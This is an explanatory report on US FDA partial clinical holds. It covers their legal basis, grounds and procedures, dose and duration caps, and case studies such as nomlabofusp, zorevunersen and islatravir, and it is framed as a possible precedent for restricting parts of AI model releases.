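# Partial clinical holds, and whether AI releases could be held in part

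## What is a partial clinical hold?

A partial clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that stops part of the human testing of an unapproved drug and lets the rest go on. For example, FDA might forbid a company to give patients more than a certain dose, or let its trial in adults continue but stop it from opening one in children. A full clinical hold stops every trial under the same filing. FDA has had published rules on holds since 1987, and its practice under them is a possible precedent for governments that want to restrict one capability of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, or one class of its users, without blocking the whole release.

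### The filing that makes testing lawful

Under federal law, a company may not ship a new drug across state lines before FDA has approved it for sale. But approval depends on evidence from tests in people, and the drug must be shipped to the doctors who will give it in those tests, which requires an exemption. *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), an FDA staff manual for the centre that handles vaccines and other biological products, describes an investigational new drug application (IND) as a request for that exemption. The company, institution or person responsible for the trials under an IND is called the sponsor, and the doctors who give the drug and watch over the patients are called investigators.

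The rules on INDs are in part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026). A sponsor must send FDA the results of animal tests, an account of how it makes the drug, any earlier experience with the drug in people, and a protocol, or written plan, for each planned trial. The protocol sets out who may and may not enter, how many people will take part, the kind of control group, the highest planned dose, how long each person will take the drug, and how staff will monitor participants for harm. These details matter for partial holds because FDA can stop part of a trial only if it can describe that part.

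Trials generally come in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 80 of them, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with a particular disease, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 is a larger test, in several hundred to several thousand people. The phases may overlap, and one IND can cover many trials, so a sponsor may be trying higher doses in one trial while measuring the effect of a lower dose in another.

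A study arm is a group of trial participants who receive the same treatment, such as the new drug, an older drug, a placebo or a combination. A cohort is a group of participants who start treatment together, often at the same dose, before the next group begins. In a typical dose-finding trial, investigators treat a small cohort at a low dose, look at the results, and then treat another cohort at a higher dose.

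A sponsor can start testing under an IND without FDA's approval. The IND goes into effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA imposes a clinical hold, or sooner if FDA tells the sponsor to go ahead. In its *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), FDA said that it received about 1,100 INDs a year and that in 90 percent of cases the research could proceed within the 30 days.

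The 30-day wait generally applies once, to the IND, and not to each new trial. After an IND is in effect, the sponsor may begin a new trial as soon as it has sent FDA the protocol and an institutional review board (the committee that reviews research ethics at a hospital or university) has approved it. The same requirements apply to raising the dose or lengthening the treatment in an existing trial. The work under an IND can therefore grow well beyond what FDA examined in the first 30 days. When FDA issued the 1987 rules in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, it gave this as a reason for keeping hold procedures quick and informal.

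### Full and partial holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order to a sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it has, investigators may not enrol new participants and give them the drug, and patients already in the trial should stop taking it unless FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. FDA also comments on INDs and asks sponsors for more data, but according to the eCFR, these communications are only advice unless a hold order comes with them.

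FDA's centre for drugs distinguishes full from partial holds in its staff manual, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). A full hold delays or suspends all the trials under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some trials or parts of a trial. In the manual for biological products, which makes the same distinction, "clinical hold" alone means a full hold. Some FDA documents use "complete" instead of "full".

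In an invented example, a company has one IND for a new arthritis drug, with three trials under it. In trial A, healthy volunteers take single small doses. Trial B has three arms of adult patients, who take a placebo, 50 mg a day or 200 mg a day for twelve weeks. Trial C, in teenagers, has not begun. Blood tests in trial B then point to liver damage in several patients on 200 mg.

If FDA suspects that the drug is dangerous at any dose, it can impose a full hold, which stops trials A and B and keeps C from starting. If only the high dose seems dangerous, FDA can stop the 200 mg arm and let trial A and the rest of trial B continue. If FDA accepts the risk to adults but has too little information to judge the risk to teenagers, it can hold only trial C. The last two are both partial holds, which can cover either part of a trial or a whole one.

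A hold is full if it stops every trial under an IND, even if trials of the same drug continue under another IND. A university researcher and a drug's manufacturer can each test the drug under a separate IND, and a full hold on one does not by itself stop trials under the other. An order that stops the only trial under an IND is a full hold, however small the trial.

Under the drug centre's manual, FDA can also impose a partial hold while allowing every trial currently proposed under an IND to proceed. The hold then applies to additional trials, which the sponsor may not start until it has dealt with the deficiencies in the hold letter. In the arthritis example, trials A, B and C would all run, but the company could not open a fourth trial lasting a year until it had, say, finished a longer animal study. Such a hold is useful because the rule on later protocols would otherwise let the company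 submit the plan for the year-long trial, obtain the review board's approval and begin at once, and FDA would have to notice the problem and react in time. The manual for biological products leaves this variant out of its definition, which covers only clinical work that the sponsor has already requested.

### Where the power comes from

Section 505(i)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 355(i)(3)) allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to prohibit a sponsor "from conducting the investigation" at any time. FDA, which is part of the Secretary's department, exercises this power. To do so, FDA must find that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial, or have some other reason that the Secretary has established by regulation.

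That text requires the Secretary to judge the risk in light of the trial's design, the condition under study and the participants' health, among other things. All of these can differ between two trials of one drug, and participants' health can differ between two groups in a single trial. A risk can therefore be unreasonable for one group and acceptable for another, which gives partial holds some basis in the statute even though it doesn't mention holding part of an investigation.

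The regulation under the statute, section 312.42 of title 21, says in paragraph (a) that a hold may apply to "one or more of the investigations covered by an IND". This plainly lets FDA stop one trial and spare another. The regulation also allows some division within a trial. When a hold closes a trial to new patients, FDA may let existing patients stay on the drug. For certain holds on trials without a concurrent control group, such as holds imposed because the drug is in short supply, FDA ordinarily intends to stop only further enrolment.

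The staff manuals are the lowest and most specific layer. The drug centre's manual extends the partial hold to "part of a protocol", and the manual for biological products also refers to parts of a study. The manuals are the only layer where FDA sets out a general practice of holding part of a single trial.

The word "partial" does not appear in section 312.42. FDA last amended the section in August 2009, so the text in force in June 2026 is the same as the print edition, Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). In law, a partial hold is therefore a clinical hold with a narrow scope, so FDA needs the same kinds of grounds for it and the sponsor has the same right to an answer. A sponsor cannot learn from the label what it may still do, and has to read the order, which must identify the studies it covers. The definition is also fairly easy to change,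 because it is in FDA's manuals, which FDA can revise without the rulemaking needed to alter section 312.42. The two centres' definitions already differ.

FDA may move an IND to inactive status when all the investigations under it have been on hold for a year or more. A partial hold that leaves even one trial untouched does not meet that condition, however long it lasts.

FDA's explanation of the 1987 rules suggests that the agency read the phrase "one or more of the investigations" generously from the start. A commenter had objected that it would be unreasonable to stop a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. FDA answered that it would ordinarily limit the hold to the study conducted by that investigator, and said the sentence in section 312.42(a) reflected this idea. FDA was therefore prepared to treat what the commenter called one study as several. The definition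 of a clinical investigation in part 312 allows this, since it covers any experiment in which one or more people receive a drug. An arm or a cohort could fit that definition too, so the phrase could cover "part of a protocol", though this is an inference and FDA did not make the argument in 1987.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals, an American drugmaker, sued in February 2019 to overturn a partial hold and disputed FDA's legal authority to issue it, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Weighs Options Following Failed Legal Battle with FDA*. A federal district court ruled for FDA about a year later, as Mezher reported in *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit* (2020). The hold concerned long-term treatment, and Vanda's main public complaint was about the animal studies FDA wanted first. The case is therefore better evidence that partial holds can survive a lawsuit than that FDA may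 divide a protocol as finely as it likes.

### From the 1987 rules to the present manuals

FDA was using holds before it had a regulation on them. In 1983, as part of a wider effort to speed up drug development, it proposed to write the procedure into regulation and to require the director of the reviewing division to approve every hold, so that similar drugs would get similar treatment. The proposed text included the sentence on "one or more of the investigations", and the final rules, published in March 1987, kept it. In response to the comment about the six investigators, FDA added a requirement that it specify which studies the hold covers when it first contacts the sponsor.

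The drug centre issued the first version of its manual in November 1995, and the centre for biological products followed in August 1996. Congress put the clinical hold into statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, ten years after the regulation, and kept FDA's existing reasons for holds. In 1998 FDA revised section 312.42 to match the law, changing only how it answers sponsors and when trials may resume, not the scope of a hold. By October 2000, FDA was telling sponsors in public guidance that it may designate a hold as complete or partial.

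The drug centre last revised its manual in February 2018, and the other centre in January 2026. More changes may follow, though they concern the speed of the first review more than the scope of holds. In June 2026 FDA asked for comments on its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), under which outside research institutions would help sponsors prepare INDs for first trials in people. FDA would keep the 30-day clock and the sole power to impose a hold. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (2026) reported that the agency also planned to propose a rule to simplify INDs for phase 1 trials.

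### The lines along which FDA can divide testing

Most of the limits a partial hold could set correspond to something the protocol has to specify anyway. *IND Application Procedures*, FDA's public guide for sponsors, also mentions dose and duration. One of its examples of a reason for a hold is animal data too limited to support the planned dose, route or length of treatment. The option of limiting a hold to a single site comes from guidance on misconduct by investigators, in which FDA describes holds on "a study or study site".

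| Line | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Treatment above a ceiling | Treatment at or below it |
| Duration | Treatment beyond a set period | Shorter treatment |
| Patients | Treatment of one group, such as children | Treatment of other groups |
| Study arm | One treatment or combination | The other arms of the trial |
| Protocol | One whole trial | Other trials under the IND |
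| New enrolment | Entry of new participants | Treatment of those already enrolled |
| Site | The trial at one location | The trial elsewhere |

FDA can combine these lines, for instance by closing only the high-dose arm and only to new patients. Section 312.42 does not require it to choose the narrowest hold that would deal with the risk. In the 1987 exchange about the six investigators, FDA said only what it would "ordinarily" do, and the choice between a narrow hold and a full one remains largely up to the agency.

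## How does FDA impose, change and lift a partial hold?

A partial hold is legally an ordinary clinical hold, so FDA can impose one only on a ground listed in section 312.42(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The grounds

FDA may hold a phase 1 trial for any of five reasons:

- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run it.
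- The investigator brochure, a summary of what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND lacks the information FDA needs to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. This reason does not apply if the sponsor is running, has run or will soon run another trial that admits the excluded sex.

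In phases 2 and 3, FDA may impose a hold for any of these reasons, or because the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". FDA therefore can't hold a safe phase 1 trial just because its design is unlikely to produce much useful information.

Section 312.42 gives FDA extra grounds for holding trials that are not designed to be adequate and well-controlled. For instance, FDA can stop such a trial if it draws patients away from a controlled trial, or if controlled trials strongly suggest that the drug does not work. Some of these grounds involve comparing two trials, so a hold based on them will often be partial.

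Of the five general grounds, missing information is probably the best suited to a partial hold. Animal data may support four weeks of treatment at a low dose but not six months at a high dose, and FDA can then hold only the longer or higher-dose treatment. A misleading brochure is harder to address with a partial hold, because every investigator who relies on it has the same wrong information.

### From a concern to an order

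When FDA finds a possible ground for a hold, it must first try to discuss and resolve the matter with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. FDA may impose the hold if the talks fail. But a hold may become unnecessary if the sponsor agrees to lower its top dose or drop one arm. Some restrictions that would otherwise have become partial holds may therefore never appear as holds.

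In the drug centre, according to FDA, a manager at team leader level or higher must take part in these talks. In the centre for biological products, the head of the branch that raised the concern must agree that it could justify a hold before staff discuss it with the sponsor. That centre's manual, FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), also sets a target of day 21, if resources allow, for staff to request any missing information on new INDs, which leaves time for an answer before the 30-day wait ends. Since January 2026 the manual has let the centre impose a hold without discussion if staff cannot reach the sponsor by telephone or email.

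The director of the division that reviews the IND makes the decision. Division directors in the drug centre may not delegate this power, and they consult the head of their office only if they need input. The centre for biological products used to notify its senior leadership of holds, but dropped that step in January 2026. A division director can therefore stop a company's trial without a superior's approval.

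FDA can give the order by telephone, by email or in writing, with a brief explanation of its reasons. Within 30 days of imposing the hold, the division director must send a written explanation. Under both manuals, this letter also sets out what the sponsor should do to resolve the problems. It may include other comments, as long as FDA labels them as not being reasons for the hold.

When FDA holds only part of a protocol, the sponsor may be unsure during the first month exactly which parts of the trial are on hold. The regulation requires the order to name the studies but does not mention doses, arms or groups of patients. Until the letter arrives, the sponsor may have only a telephone call or a short email to go by. If the centre for biological products first gave notice by email or fax, it may arrange a follow-up call, but only to clarify the reasons for the hold, not to debate them.

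### When the sponsor has already stopped

Sponsors sometimes suspend a trial themselves after a death or an unexpected side effect. Since September 2023, the manual for biological products has allowed the centre to impose a hold after such a safety stop without first trying to resolve the matter, if the sponsor has reported the stop and is investigating the cause. If the stop is the only issue and the review team and its supervisors agree, the project manager can notify the sponsor of the hold without the branch head on the call.

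This goes further than the text of section 312.42(c), which lets FDA skip prior discussion only when the risk is immediate and serious. The centre presumably wanted it because there is little to negotiate when the sponsor has already stopped and does not yet know what went wrong. The hold is still useful because a sponsor can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but needs FDA's permission to restart after a hold.

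A recent example is KITE-753, a cancer treatment from Kite, the cell therapy company owned by the American drugmaker Gilead. Gilead (2025) describes it as a CAR T-cell therapy, made by engineering a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The cells recognise two proteins, CD19 and CD20, which makes it harder for the cancer to escape by losing one of them. Gibney (2026), in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, reported that a voluntary pause had become a partial hold on two studies in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, while the company investigated safety. Gilead disclosed the hold on October 29, 2026.

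The exact scope of the hold is unclear. Gilead's *Product Sales Excluding Veklury Increased 16%* (2026), its results announcement of the same day, refers to issues FDA cited "in pending clinical holds" but does not name KITE-753 or describe any limits. DataLookout's registry summary, *KITE-753 Clinical Trials* (2026), listed three active studies in June, including a phase 3 comparison with an older CAR T-cell therapy and a phase 1/2 trial of KITE-753 or a related product, KITE-363. These two are probably the ones on hold, because both are in the relevant kinds of lymphoma. The hold would be partial whether FDA stopped both trials entirely but let other work under the same IND continue, or stopped only some treatment within them. In the phase 1/2 trial, for example, it could have held KITE-753 and let KITE-363 continue.

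The order of events fits the rule on safety stops. FDA's centre for biological products handles CAR T-cell therapies. It is not public whether FDA talked to Kite before imposing the hold.

### Patients already in the trial

When FDA puts a trial on hold, patients stop receiving the drug by default, because the usual reason for a hold is that the drug may be hurting people. FDA can let treatment continue if stopping would also be dangerous, for instance if a patient's cancer is responding to the drug and there is no good alternative.

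Under a partial hold, the default applies only to the part FDA has stopped. If FDA held the 200 mg arm of the hypothetical arthritis trial, the regulation would not determine whether patients in that arm could move down to 50 mg, so FDA and the sponsor would have to address that in the order or a protocol change.

FDA can also include exceptions in a partial hold from the start. In August 2023 Gilead announced that FDA had placed a partial hold on magrolimab, a drug it was testing against acute myeloid leukaemia. The company had to stop screening and enrolling new patients in its US leukaemia studies, but patients already enrolled could stay on the drug. Studies of magrolimab in solid tumours continued.

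### The sponsor's response and FDA's answer

To get a hold removed, the sponsor asks in writing and submits a complete response, which addresses every issue in the hold letter. FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, either removing the hold or giving reasons for maintaining it. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)* (2000) explains how to prepare a response so that staff can recognise it as complete and track the time. According to the manual for biological products, that guidance recommends answering comments unrelated to the hold in a separate submission, since the 30-day limit does not apply to them.

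FDA's centres define a complete response slightly differently. The drug centre requires the response to address every deficiency, but not to resolve it, so a complete response can still fail to get the hold lifted. The biologics centre considers a response complete if it contains enough information for the centre to make a decision. That centre also recognises a "partial response", in which the sponsor sends some of its answer and promises more data later. A partial response is unrelated to partial holds and does not start the period in which FDA must reply.

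The centres also differ in how quickly they must tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete. The drug centre's 2018 manual allows 14 days, and the 2026 manual for biological products allows 30. If a sponsor files a response on March 1 and leaves out one item, the drug centre must tell it by March 15, but the biologics centre could wait until March 31. The 30-day review starts only when the sponsor has sent a complete response, so the later notice could add about two weeks to a hold.

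FDA's 30-day limit for answering a complete response gives the sponsor much less protection than the 30-day limit for a new IND. A trial may begin if FDA does nothing for 30 days after receiving a new IND, but a hold remains if FDA does nothing for 30 days after a complete response, because the regulation forbids the sponsor to proceed until FDA has told it that the hold is lifted. The drug centre's manual provides for rare cases in which staff miss the deadline, when they must tell the sponsor how far the review has got and what they are doing to finish it.

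Under the drug centre's manual, FDA can replace a full hold with a partial one, which lets trials go ahead "with specific restrictions". This suits cases where the sponsor's response settles the concern about a low dose but not about a high one. The centre for biological products can combine a partial hold, a continued hold and a removal in one letter. Either centre can also keep a hold in place because the response has revealed a new problem.

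When FDA replaces a full hold with a partial one, the one-year rule on inactive status also stops applying to the IND. This limit makes sense because any trial still running depends on the IND for its legal supply of the drug.

A sponsor that disagrees with FDA's reasons can ask for reconsideration under section 312.48, which covers disputes between sponsors and the agency. The paragraph of section 312.42 that grants this right sets no deadline for FDA to answer, and the hold stays in force in the meantime. A complete response is more predictable for a sponsor that can produce the missing data.

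### Nomlabofusp, from full hold to removal

Larimar Therapeutics went through most of this procedure with nomlabofusp (then called CTI-1601), a drug for Friedreich's ataxia. People with this inherited disease make too little of a protein called frataxin and gradually lose the ability to walk and speak clearly. Nomlabofusp delivers frataxin to their cells.

By early 2021 Larimar had given people in phase 1 up to 100 mg of its Friedreich's ataxia drug without any serious adverse events, according to Fierce Biotech's *Larimar's Friedreich's ataxia program free at last from FDA hold*. But several non-human primates died at the highest doses in a study meant to support longer treatment, and FDA imposed a full hold in May 2021. The patient charity Ataxia UK's running account of the case, *Larimar Therapeutics* (2021), noted that the company could not start any more trials of the drug. In August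 2022 Larimar announced that it had met with FDA to find out what information would resolve the hold.

On September 14, 2022, Larimar Therapeutics (2022) announced that FDA had lifted the full hold after 16 months and imposed a partial one. The company could treat the first cohort of a four-week, placebo-controlled phase 2 trial at 25 mg, a quarter of the highest dose it had tested in people. In a statement quoted in Endpoints News' *Still leery about animal deaths, FDA lifts a full hold on Friedreich’s*, Larimar said that FDA had accepted its trial design with one change: the agency would review the results from the 25 mg cohort before the company raised the dose in the second. In its third-quarter report, Larimar Therapeutics (2022) added that any other trials would also have to wait until FDA and the trial's data monitoring committee had reviewed those results.

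Larimar sent FDA the 25 mg data in 2023. Ataxia UK's *Larimar Therapeutics receives FDA clearance to proceed with next stage of trial* reports that FDA then cleared a second cohort at 50 mg. FDA also cleared a long-term extension study in which every participant would receive 25 mg. The partial hold remained in force but now allowed twice the dose in the short trial and much longer treatment at the lower dose. The first patient in the extension study received the drug in March 2024, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

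FDA removed the partial hold after reviewing data from both cohorts. Participants had taken the drug daily for two weeks and then every other day for two more weeks. Larimar Therapeutics (2024) announced the removal on May 20, 2024, and said it planned to raise the dose in the extension study to 50 mg once it knew more about how 25 mg affected frataxin levels.

The partial hold lasted 20 months, longer than the full hold before it, but during it Larimar completed a trial at two doses and opened another. FDA allowed 50 mg based on data from patients treated at 25 mg, which the partial hold permitted. Larimar could not have collected that data under a full hold.

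## How does FDA cap the dose while a trial continues?

The 25 mg limit on nomlabofusp was a dose cap, probably the most natural kind of partial hold. Harm often rises with the amount of a drug in the body, so FDA may allow a low dose but not a high one. FDA can also state the limit as a number and check later whether anyone exceeded it, because the sponsor supplies the drug, writes the dose into the protocol and collects records of what investigators give.

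FDA's *Preclinical Pharmacology and Toxicology Summary*, a 2005 staff briefing on the diabetes drug muraglitazar, describes a harm of this kind. Drugs of the same type cause fluid to build up in mice, rats, rabbits, dogs, monkeys and people. Higher doses worsen the buildup and can lead to heart failure. In response, some sponsors reduced the dose in phase 3 trials, and others abandoned their drugs.

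### From an animal study to a ceiling

A sponsor has to rely largely on animal studies to justify a dose it has not yet given to people. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for damage. The highest dose at which they find no harmful effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). In a six-month study of muraglitazar, rats tolerated 3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, but those on 30 mg/kg developed abnormal fat tissue. The NOAEL was therefore 3 mg/kg, although the rats might also have tolerated 10 mg/kg, which no group received.

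The same dose per kilogram can put very different amounts of drug into a rat's blood and a person's. Toxicologists therefore usually compare exposure. They take blood samples over the hours after a dose, plot the concentration against time and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). A concentration of 500 nanograms per millilitre that lasted eight hours, for example, would give an AUC of 4,000 ng·h/mL. The safety margin compares the two species:

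safety margin = AUC in animals at the NOAEL ÷ AUC in people at the planned dose

Suppose animals tolerate an exposure of 20,000 ng·h/mL, and 100 mg of the drug gives people an exposure of 4,000 ng·h/mL. The margin at 100 mg is then fivefold. If exposure rises in proportion to dose, people would reach 20,000 ng·h/mL at 500 mg, which is the ceiling with no margin. If FDA wants a tenfold margin, exposure in people must stay at or below 2,000 ng·h/mL, which caps the dose at 50 mg.

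The choice of margin is a matter of judgment, and it changes the dose cap by a factor of ten. A small margin may be reasonable if the harm is mild, reversible and easy to spot in a blood test, or if the patients are dying and have no other treatment. Healthy volunteers gain nothing from the drug, so there is less reason to accept a small margin for them.

The calculation also assumes that exposure keeps rising in proportion to dose, which it may not do. The body clears many drugs with enzymes that can only work so fast. If 500 mg exceeded their capacity, exposure might reach 40,000 ng·h/mL, twice what the animals tolerated. Repeated doses can also build up if people take the next one before they have cleared the last.

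AUC can also be the wrong measure. A rapid injection and a slow infusion may produce the same AUC, but the injection produces a much higher peak, which matters if the peak causes the harm. After an injection into the spinal fluid, the AUC measured in blood is a poor guide to the concentration around the spinal cord.

Species also differ in how sensitive they are to a given exposure. Muraglitazar, for example, needed a concentration more than 20 times higher in rats than in people to activate one of its two target receptors, so a rat could seem fine at a blood level that would strongly affect a person. The FDA briefing recommended accounting for this difference when considering harms that arise through that receptor, although the normal practice was to compare AUCs alone.

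FDA calculated muraglitazar's safety margins against a top human dose of 5 mg a day. Multiplying 5 mg by each margin gives a rough ceiling with no margin left:

| Species and length of study | Safety margin at 5 mg a day | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 3 months | 12 | 60 mg |
| Rat, 6 months | 4 to 5 | 20 to 25 mg |
| Monkey, 9 and 12 months | 2 to 3 | 10 to 15 mg |
| Dog, 1 month | 0.01 | 0.05 mg |

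The highest ceiling is 1,200 times the lowest. The studies lasted for different periods and found different effects, so they are not strictly comparable, but someone still had to choose which species' results to rely on. FDA's reviewer considered the margins adequate in every species except dogs, which were already known to be unusually sensitive to this type of drug. The long-term safety studies used monkeys instead.

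### Caps based on animal studies

Zorevunersen, formerly STK-001, shows how far a dose cap can move. The American company Stoke Therapeutics is developing it for Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic epilepsy that begins in the first year of life. Most patients have one faulty copy of a gene and make about half the normal amount of a protein that certain brain cells need. The drug is a short synthetic strand of genetic material that makes the healthy copy produce more of the protein. Doctors inject it into the spinal fluid.

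Stoke Therapeutics (2020) announced in March that FDA would allow the first part of its US trial, MONARCH, with two dose cohorts of patients aged 2 to 18. FDA put the second part, at higher doses, on partial hold until the company had done more animal tests. Stoke Therapeutics' *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to investors, gives the original dose limit as 20 mg.

Stoke said no known safety problem had prompted the hold. In its main monkey study, even the highest dose had caused no harm, and the human equivalent of that dose was higher than any dose the company planned to give. The planned doses would have passed under the simple calculation above. FDA presumably wanted a wider margin, or converted the monkey dose to a human one differently.

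At still higher doses, monkeys developed weakness in their hind legs, and at extremely high doses they had convulsions immediately after the injection. In October 2020, Stoke Therapeutics (2020) argued that the leg weakness was a known effect of this class of drugs in monkeys and was "not known to translate to the human experience". The convulsions had occurred at doses far above any planned for people, and with a more concentrated solution. FDA raised the ceiling to 30 mg, which allowed the trial to test single doses of 10, 20 and 30 mg.

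By March 2023, FDA allowed a single dose of 70 mg but kept repeated doses above 45 mg on hold (Stoke Therapeutics, 2023). Stoke was already giving repeated 70 mg doses to patients in Britain, where FDA's hold did not apply, in a separate trial called ADMIRAL. Stoke thanked FDA for reviewing clinical data from the company's ongoing studies, which probably included the British one. If so, patients outside FDA's jurisdiction helped produce the evidence for raising the American limit.

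FDA had removed the hold completely by August 7, 2024, when Stoke Therapeutics (2024) reported the decision. The hold had lasted more than four years. Across the two trials, 24 of 81 patients had side effects related to the drug, most often elevated protein in the spinal fluid or vomiting after the procedure. Eighteen patients had serious adverse events, but the company attributed these to the drug in only one patient. Repeated doses of 70 mg produced the largest reductions in convulsive seizures.

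The dose that looks most effective so far is three and a half times the original ceiling, but neither trial had a control group, so these results do not yet settle how well the drug works. The phase 3 trial compares the drug with a sham procedure, using two doses of 70 mg followed by two of 45 mg. By August, 162 patients had enrolled (Rich, 2026, *Stoke Therapeutics' Dravet Trial Tops Enrollment Target With Zero Dropouts*). Results are due in the third quarter of 2027 (Wilder, 2026, *Stoke Therapeutics Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

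With OAV101, a gene therapy from the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, FDA acted on damage that researchers had already seen in animals. OAV101 treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, by giving patients a working copy of the gene they lack. Novartis already sold it as Zolgensma, an infusion into a vein for children under two. Older children weigh more and would need very large doses by that route. A small fixed dose into the spinal fluid avoids this problem, as a Novartis scientist explained in BioSpace's *Novartis’ Intrathecal Zolgensma Effective in Older Children*.

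But the spinal route raised a different concern. According to BioSpace's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Novartis’ Gene Therapy Trial*, Novartis's subsidiary AveXis told health authorities that it had found inflammation in animals' dorsal root ganglia, the clusters of sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord. Pharmaphorum's *Novartis cleared to restart trials of new Zolgensma delivery route* reported that some of the animals' nerve cells had also degenerated. In October 2019 FDA imposed a partial hold, which CGTLive described as covering the high-dose group of STRONG, a phase 1 trial.

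A ceiling matters more for a treatment like this than for a daily pill. Patients get it once, and doctors cannot remove it or lower the dose if nerve damage appears a month later. Testing a slightly higher dose in people is therefore riskier than it was with zorevunersen. Novartis instead ran a larger toxicology study in primates, and FDA lifted the hold based on those data, as Novartis (2021) announced that August.

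Novartis then ran STEER, a larger trial of the spinal treatment, in which adverse events were about equally common in the treated and comparison groups. In November 2025 FDA approved the treatment, as Itvisma, for patients aged two and over with the relevant gene mutation. Everyone gets the same dose, whatever their age or weight (CGTLive, 2025).

### Caps based on harm in patients

Trials in people can expose harms even after animal testing. By late 2021, the American drugmaker Merck had seen lymphocyte counts fall in some participants in trials of its HIV drug islatravir. The affected lymphocytes included CD4+ T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. That December, FDA imposed holds on INDs for several forms of the drug. PharmaCompass' *Merck-Gilead's weekly HIV combo maintains viral suppression* reproduces Merck's announcement, which lists pills and implants to prevent infection, an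 injection, and a once-daily treatment pill that combined islatravir with doravirine, another Merck drug.

FDA's holds on islatravir covered the daily pill too, so no low-dose arm continued. Merck suspended 13 trials in all, according to BioSpace's *Merck Resumes Trials on HIV Hopeful, But Drops PrEP Bid For Now*. Merck then looked for a lower dose that it expected to affect lymphocytes no more than standard HIV drugs do. FDA allowed new phase 3 trials at that dose but kept studies at the old doses on hold, which in effect capped the dose. Patients who had been taking 0.75 mg a day could move into a study of the lower dose.

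On April 21, 2026, FDA approved the combination as Idvynso, with 0.25 mg of islatravir, a third of the earlier daily dose. It is for adults whose HIV is already under control with other drugs (Merck, 2026). In the trials behind the approval, 708 people took the combination, and in one of those trials researchers saw no clinically meaningful change in lymphocyte or CD4+ counts over time (Pharmacy Times, 2026). In another trial, Merck found that CD4+ counts rose as much on the combination as on a standard three-drug pill.

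These results are good evidence that the harm depended on the dose. They also show that a dose cap can allow only part of a programme to continue. When Merck restarted the trials, it kept developing islatravir as a treatment but dropped its use for prevention.

BNT326/YL202 is a cancer drug from the Chinese company MediLink Therapeutics and its German partner BioNTech. Its antibody attaches to a protein on cancer cells and carries a cell-killing drug to them. MediLink was testing doses from 0.5 to 5.5 mg/kg in patients with advanced lung or breast cancer who had already had many other treatments.

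Three of the first 54 patients died. Clinical Trials Arena (2024) attributed the deaths to the treatment and reported that two occurred in the 4.0 mg/kg cohort. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts trial of BioNTech-MediLink ADC over 'significant risk of illness'* reported that the third patient was in the seventh and highest dose group. Beaney (2024), in *FDA greenlights BioNTech/Medilink’s cancer trial at lower dose after deaths*, explained that FDA was also concerned about low counts of neutrophils, which are white blood cells that fight infection, and about painful inflammation of the mouth and gut lining.

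The partial hold, announced on June 17, 2024, stopped the enrolment of new patients, as 1stOncology's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Phase 1 Trial of BNT326/YL202* (2024) reported. It was not a dose cap, although FDA's stated concern was the risk at higher doses. Onco This Week's *US FDA puts partial clinical hold on BNT326/YL202 trial* specified that the enrolment stop applied in the United States.

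MediLink reanalysed its data, rewrote the information for investigators and patients, and changed the protocol. FDA lifted the partial hold on August 15, according to BioNTech's *Lift of Partial Clinical Hold for BNT326/YL202* (2024). The dose cap came at that point, with the companies planning to focus on doses of 3 mg/kg or less, where they considered the side effects manageable and had seen signs that the drug worked.

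That limit has a weaker legal basis than zorevunersen's did. Stoke could not exceed its ceiling until FDA changed the hold. Once FDA had lifted MediLink's hold, the company could return to a higher dose under the ordinary rule for new protocols, without waiting for FDA's permission. In practice, a company would be unlikely to do this without asking FDA first if three patients had just died in its trial.

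### Limits on duration

FDA can also limit exposure by capping how long people take a drug. In the earlier example, 100 mg a day gives a daily exposure of 4,000 ng·h/mL, which adds up to 120,000 over 30 days and 720,000 over 180 days. Some harms depend on this total, while others, such as cancer, may need time to develop.

The clearest case concerns drugs, such as muraglitazar, that activate peroxisome proliferator-activated receptors (PPARs), which help regulate how the body uses fat and sugar. In the mid-2000s FDA told developers of these drugs that they could not begin any trial longer than six months until they had completed two-year cancer studies in rodents. BioWorld reported that FDA announced this in letters and at an industry meeting. FDA would not accept quicker tests in genetically modified mice instead, according to *Current Status of Carcinogenicity Assessment of Peroxisome Proliferator-Activated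 Receptor Agonists* (Aoki, 2007).

By 2005 FDA had reviewed two-year studies of 11 such drugs. As a class, they caused tumours in mice and rats of both sexes and in several organs. Many caused tumours at every dose, including doses that gave the animals about the same exposure as patients would have. FDA may have limited duration rather than dose because a dose low enough to leave a safety margin would probably have been too low to treat diabetes.

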